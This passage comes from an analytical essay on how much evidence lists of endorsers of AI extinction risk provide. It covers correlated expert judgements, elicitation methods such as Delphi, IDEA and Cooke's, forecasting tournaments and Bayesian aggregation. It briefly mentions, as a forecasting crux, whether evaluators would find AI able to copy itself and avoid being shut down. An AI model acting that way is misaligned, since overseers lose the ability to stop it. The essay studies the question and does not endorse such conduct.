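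Signing the accord therefore doesn't commit anyone to concern about AI risk. A company that thinks extinction is impossible would still want to stop its agents from hacking other firms, if only to avoid lawsuits. The accord's title could easily mislead someone searching official documents for endorsers. On the same day, Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so a search for the new term would return routine memos that could be mistaken for endorsements.

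The American government may have evidence of its own, but outsiders can't see it. An executive order in June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models, and the White House chose not to publish it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to these systems (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). If officials would stay silent whatever the reviews found, their silence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the models are safe.

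The clearest official dissent came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, two days after Coxon resigned. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) covered his remarks at a defence industry conference in Washington. Constantin reports that Michael called the warning a "doom loop". The Chinese financial journalist 杨 reports in *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类* that Michael attributed the alarm to fear of data centres and of change, and thought that markets, cooperation within the industry and work with government could deal with any harm.

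Michael presumably has access to secret information about military AI, so his dissent could be informative. But he cited no test or finding to support it. He also leads the effort to spread AI through the armed forces, and he had conducted the Pentagon's failed negotiations with Anthropic, which wanted extra safeguards on military use. By the time he spoke, his department had labelled the company a threat to its supply chain, was fighting it in court, and had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other suppliers. An official in that position would probably have dismissed a warning from Anthropic's staff whether or not it was right, so his dissent is very weak evidence against it.

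Michael also does not speak for the whole government. The commerce secretary had said that Anthropic had settled its differences with the government, and members of Congress were drafting laws to guard against the danger that Michael dismissed. Counting the United States as one endorser or one dissenter would hide that disagreement.

### What secret tests could add

Governments can run some tests that nobody else can. For example, finding out whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon requires knowledge that governments keep secret. The British government gave this reason when it founded its AI Safety Institute, arguing that only governments could evaluate matters of national security. The result of such a test would be new evidence even to readers who know every published argument.

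Much of that value disappears if the government issues a warning but withholds the test result. Suppose a test detects a dangerous system 80% of the time and raises a false alarm about a safe one 10% of the time. A published alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 8. Now suppose ministers warn the public 90% of the time after an alarm, and 30% of the time without one because campaigners or colleagues have persuaded them. Someone who hears only the warning should multiply the odds by about 2.2. The government could preserve most of the alarm's value as evidence by publishing what the test measured and how often it gives false alarms, while withholding the dangerous details.

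Officials with access to secrets often speak about AI risk without claiming to have found evidence of it. The House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, who said in 2025 that it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential for harm. He added that his service and others would be expected to think deeply about it. A security service could sensibly take this attitude towards almost any possible danger, so his remarks are hardly evidence that MI5 has seen signs of this one.

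Allied governments also share what they learn. Britain's AI Security Institute informs policymakers in other countries, and in June 2026 Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety. Several governments could therefore warn of the same danger on the basis of one set of British tests, and outsiders may have no way to tell.

Governments have relied before on secret evidence that they had not checked independently. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American officials said that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. Much of that claim came from one Iraqi informant in Germany, codenamed Curveball, whose reports reached the Americans through German intelligence. He later admitted that he had made the story up. Several agencies had handled his reports, but the Americans had never questioned him themselves before the war. For AI, the equivalent safeguard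 would be for institutes in two countries to test the same model separately, each using tests it had designed alone, and to compare results only after both had written them down.

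## How can experts be asked so that their judgements stay separate?

Researchers who collect probabilities from experts can have each expert answer alone first, just as two institutes can write down their results before comparing them. Each expert hears from the others only afterwards, or not at all. A fixed procedure of this kind is a form of structured elicitation. The main procedures differ in what experts can learn from one another after the first answer, and experiments on groups show why that matters.

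### What changes when people see other guesses

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues published an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of twelve, the students estimated figures such as the number of murders in Switzerland in one year, and they answered each question five times. In some groups, students never saw one another's answers. In others, they saw either the group's average or everyone's answers after each round. All the students earned money for accuracy. When students could see others' answers, their own became more similar and they grew more confident, but the groups' averages hardly improved.

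A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. For any set of guesses,

(error of the average)² = average squared error − average squared distance from the average

A crowd's average can be good because its members are good, or because they are wrong in different directions. Suppose three people guess 70, 100 and 160 when the right answer is 100. Their average is 110. If each moves halfway to that average, the guesses become 90, 105 and 135, and the average squared error falls from 1,500 to 450. The individual guesses are more accurate overall, but the average is still 110, and the variance of the guesses has fallen by the same amount as the error. If each instead moves three quarters of the way, the guesses become 100, 107.5 and 122.5. The right answer is now the lowest guess, so someone judging by the range of opinion would think it barely possible. Lorenz and colleagues also found that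 the truth moved towards the edge of the range.

Influence can also make a group's estimate more accurate. In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola had 1,360 people estimate quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, and most of them exchanged answers in networks of 40. Where everybody had the same number of neighbours, the average became more accurate, because people whose first guess was good tended to revise it less. In the example, if the person who said 100 stays put and the other two move halfway, the average improves from 110 to 108. In other networks, everybody could see one central person, and the group moved towards that person's guess, so its average improved only when that guess lay in the right direction.

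Discussion of AI risk looks more like the second kind of network, since a few famous people have most of the audience. The benefit in the first kind also depends on the better-informed people keeping their views. Yudkowsky has kept his views on AI risk, but so have people who think his estimate is absurd, so we can't tell who is better informed by who refuses to budge.

### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's method

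The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire privately and give reasons. The organisers then send everybody a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts may revise their answers. After two or more rounds, the organisers report the final answers and how closely they agree. Because the experts don't know who gave which answer, a famous expert's answer carries no more weight than anyone else's, unless the reasons reveal who wrote them.

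*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025 the experts rated up to 24 kinds of AI risk, skipping any they didn't know about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. In October, and again in November, they saw charts of everybody's answers along with the anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers.

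The procedure keeps the experts' first answers separate, but its later rounds have weaknesses. Later questionnaires arrived with each person's earlier answers already filled in, which saves time but makes leaving them unchanged the easiest choice. Only 214 of the 272 participants completed all three rounds, and dropout can reduce measured dissent without anyone changing their mind. If 20 of 100 experts dissent, and half of the dissenters leave because they are tired of being in the minority, dissent falls from 20% to 11%.

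Anonymity also cannot undo connections that existed before the study. Saeri and colleagues invited people from a database they had built from conferences, publications and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let people nominate themselves through an open form. They acknowledge that self-nominated experts may be more worried than others. Many of the paper's authors were also on its expert panel, so a reader who counts both the panel and the authors counts those people twice.

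Assuming organisations carry on as they are, experts gave an average probability of catastrophe by 2030 of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, and of 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities. These headline figures are not p(doom) estimates, because "catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. An expert who expected one very expensive cyberattack could give a high figure without expecting many deaths.

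Researchers at the University of Melbourne developed the IDEA protocol, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Each expert first investigates the question and gives a private estimate, usually a lowest and highest plausible value and a best guess. The group then sees the estimates and discusses them with a facilitator, who asks the experts to explain their differences and clarify words they had understood differently. Finally, each expert gives a second private estimate, and the organisers average the results. The experts don't have to reach agreement, so they have one less reason to give in to the others.

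When experts give estimates before and after a discussion, the first set contains their independent impressions and the second contains their all-things-considered views. Discussion can bring out evidence that only one expert had, but it also makes the second estimates depend on one another. If organisers publish only the second set, readers can't tell how much evidence the group's agreement provides.

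Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft, put the emphasis on testing the experts. In his method each expert also answers a set of questions to which the organisers know, or will soon know, the answers. For every quantity the expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, and should expect the true value to fall below the low one 5% of the time and above the high one 5% of the time. With twenty test questions, that means about two surprises. An expert with eight surprises has been far too sure. The weight of an expert's other answers is then

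weight = calibration × information

where calibration measures how well the surprises match the stated 5% and 5%, and information measures how narrow the ranges were. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight at all.

In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared this weighting with a plain average in 33 studies, each time holding back some test questions to check the result. Weighting did better in 26. It protects a group against eminent people who are overconfident. But a handful of people often get most of the weight, so private errors cancel out less, and weighting doesn't correct a mistake that all the good scorers share.

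| Procedure | What experts learn before their final answer | What it protects | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Others' answers and reasons, without names | First answers, and freedom from the pull of famous names | Separate final answers, and perhaps the dissenters |
| IDEA | Others' estimates and live discussion | First answers, and the right to go on disagreeing | Separate final answers |
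| Cooke's method | Usually nothing | The result, against overconfident experts | Most of the crowd, if few score well |

### A tournament in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute has done the most to apply such procedures to AI risk. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI or biological weapons. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about near-term events.

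*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report that relies on the tournament's results, describes its stages. Participants first submitted their own forecasts, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Next the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists, and the merged teams argued and forecast again. Finally, teams read another team's summary and could revise their forecasts once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and some prizes rewarded persuasive arguments.

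At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that neither side had persuaded the other much.

Two groups spent months in contact, with money offered for changing minds, and their forecasts stayed about a factor of eight apart. This counts against the view that people simply drift towards the opinion around them. But some participants had little discussion. One wrote afterwards that only about a third of their group joined in, and another that nobody in theirs got a discussion going. A biology specialist with little to add on the AI questions recalled following what everyone else was predicting, so their forecast copied the others, even though the procedure had first asked for a private answer.

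### Did the better forecasters worry more or less?

Some of the tournament's questions had short deadlines, and 38 of 172 now have answers. Those answers show how often the participants are right, which we need to know to apply a jury theorem and can't learn from a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results.

Both groups underestimated AI. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. The other three AI results were scores on standard tests.

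| Outcome | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio favouring the specialists' picture of AI progress over the superforecasters'. Their product is about 65, which would be strong evidence if the four results were independent. But the results mostly reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, and a forecaster who missed that would be wrong on all four. The combined ratio is probably closer to one of the individual ratios than to their product.

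The specialists' readiness to expect change made them less accurate on other questions. Superforecasters had predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists had predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The median of everybody's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, as one would expect if many errors were not shared between forecasters. Two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue", were still more accurate than the individual forecasters.

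The correlations between accuracy on these questions and views about long-term risk were all close to zero. People who forecast well in the short run were about as worried about extinction as people who forecast badly, so neither the worried nor the unworried can claim to have the better forecasters. Weighting the participants by their scores, as Cooke does, would hardly change the estimate of extinction risk. Skill at short-run and long-run forecasting may still be related, since 38 answers are a small test and many of them concerned slow-moving trends.

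Forecasters, whether human or AI, also need feedback to learn, and extinction provides none. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. Researchers need to learn how quickly that success fades on other kinds, such as questions about what would follow if something else happened first. An AI forecaster has read most of the essays that persuaded the endorsers, so its agreement with them would not be an independent opinion.

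### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried people

In July 2023 Alexander suggested a reason why the tournament changed few minds. Many participants were new to the arguments about AI and had to take them in while working through dozens of other questions. By then the institute had run a smaller project on AI alone, in April and May 2023, with eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were concerned. Over eight weeks they read, forecast and argued in writing and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31.

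The median skeptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. (The term covered extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.) The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons other than the skeptics' arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

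Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations of why the gap persisted. They found little support for lack of effort or understanding, since both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. They found only slightly more support for different expectations about the next few years. Participants looked for cruxes, the questions answerable by 2030 that would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7.

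The groups' forecasts were closer for longer periods. The median probability that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, the skeptics gave 30% and the concerned 40%. They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

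The two groups reasoned from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, though they said they would respond to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The concerned started from what happened to large mammals when a cleverer species arrived. Because each group shared a starting point, its members could also share a blind spot, whether they were superforecasters or safety researchers. Eleven people reasoning from the same starting point are somewhat like Barnett's millions of chicken experts, who all used one method.

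Some skeptics described a 1% risk as high, and one thought a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. Whether a count of endorsers includes these skeptics depends on what "serious" means.

The project's medians can't be used to estimate what experts in general believe, because the institute chose participants for their strong disagreement. The concerned participants came through referrals from the staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and from the wider effective altruism community. That whole side therefore came from the circles in which p(doom) estimates get counted twice. The useful finding is that participants kept their views throughout careful argument and gave reasons an onlooker might not have guessed.

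For each group, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a trusted colleague's change of mind would be a sign of surprising news, though people may also want to agree with their peers. Either way, a later survey of the same people would collect estimates already influenced by one another.

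### A panel that answers every month

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its white paper, covers 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. It attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts, which an average over the panel hides. The rest is presumably each expert's own uncertainty.

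The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's estimates of the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The questions assumed either slow progress, with AI still only a capable assistant in 2030, or rapid progress, with AI matching or beating the best humans at mental and physical work.

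| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers came three months before Coxon's resignation, so the September warnings can't have shaped them. Part of the difference between a 2% estimate and a 10% one comes from beliefs about AI in 2030, and we will know within four years which beliefs were right. The panel thought much smaller disasters were far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

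The panel has tended to underestimate how fast AI will progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in an earlier round of questions, AI test results had outpaced most members' near-term forecasts. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that the best model at the end of the year would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

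Asking the same people twice shows who changed their answers, which surveying a new sample each time can't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 for the second time in nine months. On the scale, 8 is comparable to electricity and the maximum, 10, to the rise of humans. Experts went from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. About three quarters of all participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The institute publishes each round, so members could have been reading one another's forecasts as well as the news.

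Experts can expect AI to have a large impact and still expect that impact to be good. In the same survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, published two rounds later, reports that the median expert thought rapid progress would raise American life expectancy to 95 by 2100, compared with 85 under slow progress. The same panel can produce frightening or hopeful numbers depending on what the organisers ask.

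One of the panel's questions also shows how easily forecasts about opinions can be mistaken for forecasts about the world. To learn how likely each progress scenario was, the institute asked members what percentage of the panel would choose it as the best description at the end of 2030. Its report first presented the answers as the probability of each scenario. But a member who was certain that exactly 25% of the panel would choose rapid progress would answer 25% while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it. Readers pointed this out on the forum page for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected both the report and the post.

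### Rewarding honesty when nobody knows the answer

Predictions about other people's answers have a better use. In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a method he called the Bayesian truth serum, which pays people for honest answers to questions that nobody can check. Each person gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The payment has two parts. One rewards accurate predictions, and the other depends on

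log (share who gave your answer ÷ average share that people predicted for it)

An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of researchers put the risk of AI catastrophe above 10%, and the average prediction was that 25% would. The ratio of actual to predicted share is 40/25, or 1.6, for that answer and 60/75, or 0.8, for the other.

The method rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A worried researcher will usually expect more colleagues to be worried than an unworried researcher does, and so will expect "worried" to be a more common answer than people on average predict. Prelec proved that if everyone else answers honestly, answering honestly is also your best strategy, provided the group is large and people interpret their opinions in the same way. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec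 tried the method on more than 2,000 psychologists, asking whether they had used questionable research practices. Those given an incentive of this kind admitted to more.

The same two questions can sometimes find the right answer when the majority is wrong. In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 60 people in 100 wrongly believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 80% to agree with them. The other 40 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know the mistake is common and expect 70% to make it. The average prediction is that 76% will say Philadelphia, but only 60% do, so the correct answer, "not Philadelphia", is surprisingly popular. The method works because the people who know the answer also know why others go wrong.

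Experts on AI risk may not fit that pattern. Both camps think they understand the other's mistake, and the 2023 project found that each could state the other's case. Researchers' predictions of their colleagues' views may also depend on news coverage. If press quotes from skeptics lead researchers to underestimate how many colleagues are worried, worry will be surprisingly popular whether or not the danger is real.

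No published survey of AI risk seems to have used the truth serum. The 2022 tournament came closest. Because it couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, it asked participants to predict the typical forecasts of the specialists and of the superforecasters, and rewarded the most accurate predictions. This gives people a reason to think hard about a question with no checkable answer, but it relies on the assumption that careful people will converge on the truth. Someone who notices a mistake that everybody else is making has no incentive to report it.

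The truth serum, which pays people for honest answers, would help when employees hide or exaggerate a worry, but it can't separate opinions that influenced one another before the survey began. A researcher who truthfully reports a figure borrowed from a colleague would earn as much as one who worked it out alone, so the questionnaire would also have to ask where the figure came from.

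## How far should a count of endorsers move a reader?

Most readers see a list of names rather than a panel's separate answers, and they know that many of the people listed have read the same essays or worked together. A thousand such endorsers provide less evidence than a thousand independent ones would. To use the list, a reader has to estimate how many independent endorsers it is equivalent to, and then how far that number should change their mind.

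### How many opinions are a thousand names worth?

The usual estimate is the effective number of opinions, meaning the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as the correlated ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ is the average correlation between two people's errors. ρ is 0 if knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's, and 1 if everybody always makes the same error.

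The formula comes from the variance of an average, as McCaul (2026) shows in *The Phases of Hierarchy*. Suppose n people estimate a quantity, and each person's error is zero on average and has variance v. To find the variance of the group's average, square the sum of the errors and divide by n². The square contains n terms in which an error multiplies itself, each worth v on average. It also contains n(n − 1) terms in which two people's errors multiply each other, each worth ρv. So

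variance of the average = v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

The average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

For 1,000 people, a correlation of 0.05 gives the equivalent of about 20 independent opinions, and a correlation of 0.2 gives about 5. Adding more people can't raise this effective number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the limits are 20 and 5 in these two cases. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low".

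Nobody has measured the correlation among endorsers of AI risk concern, because that would take a set of questions with known answers. Kohli (2026) used such questions in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Each asked how one short text relates to another, and the majority answer of a hundred people was treated as correct. Nine AI models were worth only about 2.2 independent votes. Panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. With that correlation, 1,000 people would be worth between 6 and 12 independent opinions. Judging the future of AI is a very different task, but endorsers who read one another's work and talk to one another probably share at least as many errors as strangers answering language questions.

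### From opinions to odds

Suppose that each independent endorsement multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by 1.5. Someone who treated 1,000 endorsers as independent would multiply the odds by 1.5^1000, a number with 177 digits. Five independent endorsements would multiply them by only 7.6, raising a reader's probability from 10% to 46%.

Using the effective number as a count in this way is only a rule of thumb, because the formula describes how far an average of estimates tends to be from the true value, while a signature is a yes or a no. How far signatures should move the odds depends on how probable the whole pattern of answers is if the risk is serious, compared with how probable it is if the risk isn't. *More, better or different?* (2024) notes that groups with different correlations can be equally likely to reach the right decision.

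The rule of thumb fails badly in a case from McCaul. There is a 20% chance that everybody copies one person's answer, and otherwise they all answer independently. The correlation is 0.2, so the rule multiplies the odds by 7.6 whatever the answers are. But if all 1,000 people endorse the claim, they almost certainly copied, and their endorsements together multiply the odds by only 1.5, the same as a single endorsement. If 600 endorse it and 400 refuse, they can't have copied, and the lead of 200 multiplies the odds by a number with 36 digits.

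### A model with a common source

A full Bayesian model includes any source that people share. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) work through a small model of this kind in *The problem of dependency*. A listener starts by thinking a storm is 50% likely. When a friend reports that one is coming, the probability rises to 68%. If a second friend agrees, it rises to 82% if the two saw different forecasts, but to only 76% if they saw the same one. More friends who saw that forecast could never raise it past 80%, the forecast's accuracy.

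The same kind of model works for endorsers. Suppose they all see the same evidence, which looks alarming with probability 71% if the risk is serious and 29% if it isn't. Each person endorses the concern with probability 74% if the evidence looks alarming and 26% if it looks reassuring. One endorsement still multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by 1.5, and the correlation is still 0.2. A clear majority among 1,000 people shows that the evidence looks alarming, so it multiplies the odds by 71/29, or about 2.4. The first endorser accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the other 999 people together add a factor of only 1.6.

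The table repeats the calculation for other correlations, again with 1,000 people and a ratio of 1.5 for a single endorsement.

| Correlation | Effective number | Odds multiplied by, rule of thumb | Odds multiplied by, common source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91 | About 10 million billion | 19 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 3,300 | 5.1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

The two methods roughly agree when the correlation is high. When it is low, the rule of thumb is wrong because it treats the shared part of people's errors as if it could cancel out. At a correlation of 0.05, it overstates the effect by a factor of more than 600.

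A reader also has to choose a prior and a ratio for one endorsement. The next table shows the reader's final probability that the risk is serious. It starts from a prior of 10%, a correlation of 0.2 and a ratio of 1.5, and changes one of them at a time.

| Change | Rule of thumb | Common source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 21% |
| Prior of 1% | 7% | 2% |
| Prior of 50% | 88% | 71% |
| Correlation of 0.05 | 99.7% | 36% |
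| Correlation of 0.5 | 20% | 16% |
| Ratio of 1.2 | 22% | 14% |
| Ratio of 3 | 96% | 49% |

If the endorsers share a common source, the reader's conclusion depends most on the reader's prior, which a list of names doesn't provide. It depends next on the ratio, which reflects how reliable the shared evidence is. Under the rule of thumb, the result depends heavily on the correlation, and nobody knows it well enough to choose between 0.05 and 0.2. The choice of method can therefore matter more than any number used in it.

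The common-source column is the better guide for AI because so many endorsers rely on the same arguments. On these figures, a reader who knows nothing else about the subject should multiply the odds by between two and five on seeing a long list of endorsers. A reader who has already weighed the shared evidence should multiply them by much less.

Even this model leaves a lot out. Pilditch and colleagues point out that conferring, training together and seeing the same evidence can all produce the same correlation but require different discounts. They also add a third friend, Danny, who hears the first two and passes on a conclusion. To use Danny's report, the listener has to know how well Danny allowed for the overlap between the other two, which is the problem the model was supposed to solve. Most endorsers are in Danny's position, so we don't have a complete model of them.

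Agreement can also be suspiciously strong. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) model witnesses who pick a guilty suspect out of a police line-up 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also suppose that one line-up in 10,000 is so badly run that nearly every witness picks the suspect, guilty or not. Under these assumptions, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three, because ten witnesses would hardly ever agree unless something had steered them. The Sanhedrin similarly acquitted a defendant whom all its judges condemned.

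If a group that would normally contain some dissenters is unanimous, a reader should suspect a common influence. This would apply if every employee of a large laboratory expressed the same fear, or if every employee of another dismissed it. It does not apply to a petition, which is unanimous by design.

### The same discount for skeptics

People who say the danger is exaggerated have also read one another's work. In the common-source model, if a clear majority of 1,000 people reject the concern, the odds that it is justified fall by a factor of 2.4, however eminent the 1,000 are.

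*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the opinions of its 111 experts fell into two clusters. Experts who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals and that people could always switch them off. The other cluster expected advanced AIs to develop drives of their own. The author recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample from one fellowship in Cambridge. If the opinions in each cluster rest on one shared picture of what AI is, comparing the number of people in each is closer to comparing two opinions than 111.

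Skeptics of the extinction warning hold different views, as its signers do. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is worried that people will use AI to oppress and kill other people. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, expects "the most magical age in human history". A count of people who reject the warning would include both. Messer adds that everyone who tells the story of humanity's death "is selling you something". It is fair to ask whether endorsers have something to sell, and just as fair to ask the same of Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, or LeCun, who runs one.

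The same discount applies to the many unworried experts whom skeptics could point to in the past. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio writes that he had been unconcerned because he believed arguments common in the field, mainly that human-level AI was decades to centuries away. In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book about losing control of AI and followed its reasoning, but kept "somehow looking the other way". If many of his colleagues relied on the same estimate, their lack of concern should count as a handful of independent opinions at most. Researchers' forecasts of human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which suggests that many of them did rely on it.

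Some people outside the field also took their lack of concern from others. The historian Rutger Bregman writes that he "nodded along" while critics called AI a con, and thought that young researchers worried about rogue AI were wasting their talent. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) sides with the researchers because he thinks they have a better record of predictions. His change of mind is some evidence of whose forecasts look good to an attentive outsider. But he has switched from trusting one group to trusting another, so a reader should count his endorsement much like that of the neighbour who repeats a weather forecast.

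### One person with a different route

Suppose 1,000 people have each estimated the risk, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another. Together, their estimates are worth about five independent ones. Adding another 1,000 people with the same correlation would raise that number only from 4.98 to 4.99. Adding one equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it from about five to about six, roughly a hundred times the increase from the second thousand.

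When one person has evidence separate from that of 1,000 endorsers, a simple average gives her too little weight, one part in 1,001. A reader should give her about a sixth. She can outweigh the whole crowd if her evidence is good enough. If the crowd multiplies the odds by 2.4 and her evidence divides them by 3, the reader should end up slightly less worried than before hearing from anyone.

It is hard to tell from job titles whether people reached a view separately. Among Kohli's nine AI models, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 AI judges to check product labels for online shops, found that background made more of a difference. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. So a different background makes judgements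 more independent, but only partly, and two researchers at rival laboratories may have learned the same arguments from the same people.

### Changing one's mind at a cost

It is harder to conclude that your life's work may be dangerous than to sign a statement that everyone expects you to sign. Bengio had been doing AI research since 1986, and he says it is painful to face the idea that he may have contributed to something greatly destructive. (The BBC ran a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he denies saying so.) ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to revise his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years.

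Suppose a researcher in his position would come to share the concern with probability 10% if the risk were serious and 1% if it weren't, because so many influences work against it. His change of mind then multiplies the odds that the risk is serious by 10, more than the five effective endorsements did. But the colleagues who saw the same evidence and didn't change their minds count too. If they judged independently, each one multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.99, or 0.91, so about 24 of them cancel the one who changed.

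In TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio says that he and Hinton came to very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". So neither simply copied the other at first, though both were reacting to the same chatbots. By the time he wrote his essay, Bengio was also using Hinton's argument that computers can share what they learn far faster than people can. Their first statements are therefore closer to two independent opinions than their later ones are.

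The rule has to apply in both directions. If a safety researcher gives up her salary and a circle of friends because she has come to think the danger is exaggerated, her decision is the same kind of evidence for her view.

### Questions to ask of any list of names

- What exactly did these people affirm or deny, and could they have had another reason for doing so?
- How many people did the organisers ask, and how many of those refused?
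- Where did each person's evidence come from? Put everyone who relies on the same essay, test or colleague in one group, and count the groups.
- How likely would these people have been to agree if the claim were false?
- What did they think before, what changed their minds, and what did the change cost them?
- Would a list of people on the other side do any better on these questions?
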